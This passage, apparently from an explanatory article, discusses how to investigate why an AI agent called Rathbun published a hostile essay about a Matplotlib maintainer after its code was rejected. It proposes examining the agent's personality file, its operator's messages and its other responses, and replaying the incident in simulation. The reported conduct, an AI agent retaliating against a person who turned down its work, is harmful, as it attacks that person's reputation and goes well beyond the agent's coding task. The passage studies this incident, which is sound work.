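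Establishing motive requires better records of each case. According to the AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* entry, neither the operator nor the underlying model had been identified. Shambaugh asked for the full history of Rathbun's personality file, which would show whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines, and whether they were there before the rejection. The operator's messages from those 59 hours would show whether anyone ordered the attack. Any notes the agent made between reading the rejection and publishing the essay would show its aims, or at least what it wrote about them.

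Rathbun submitted code to many projects, so its responses to other rejections would also be useful evidence. If it took technical criticism calmly and attacked only when someone rejected it for being an AI, it was responding to something it treated as an injustice, whether or not it felt wronged. If it was just as combative about every closed request, the personality file would be the better explanation.

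With the file and the right model, researchers could also replay the rejection hundreds of times in a closed simulation to measure how often that one agent writes such an essay. They could then change one detail at a time. They might remove "Don't stand down" from the file, or tell the agent that Matplotlib had shut down for good and that nobody would ever read its blog. An agent that was only trying to get its code accepted would have no reason to write the essay after being told this. One that wrote it anyway might be following the usual pattern of an online quarrel, or might want to condemn Shambaugh for its own sake. Researchers would need further tests to tell which.
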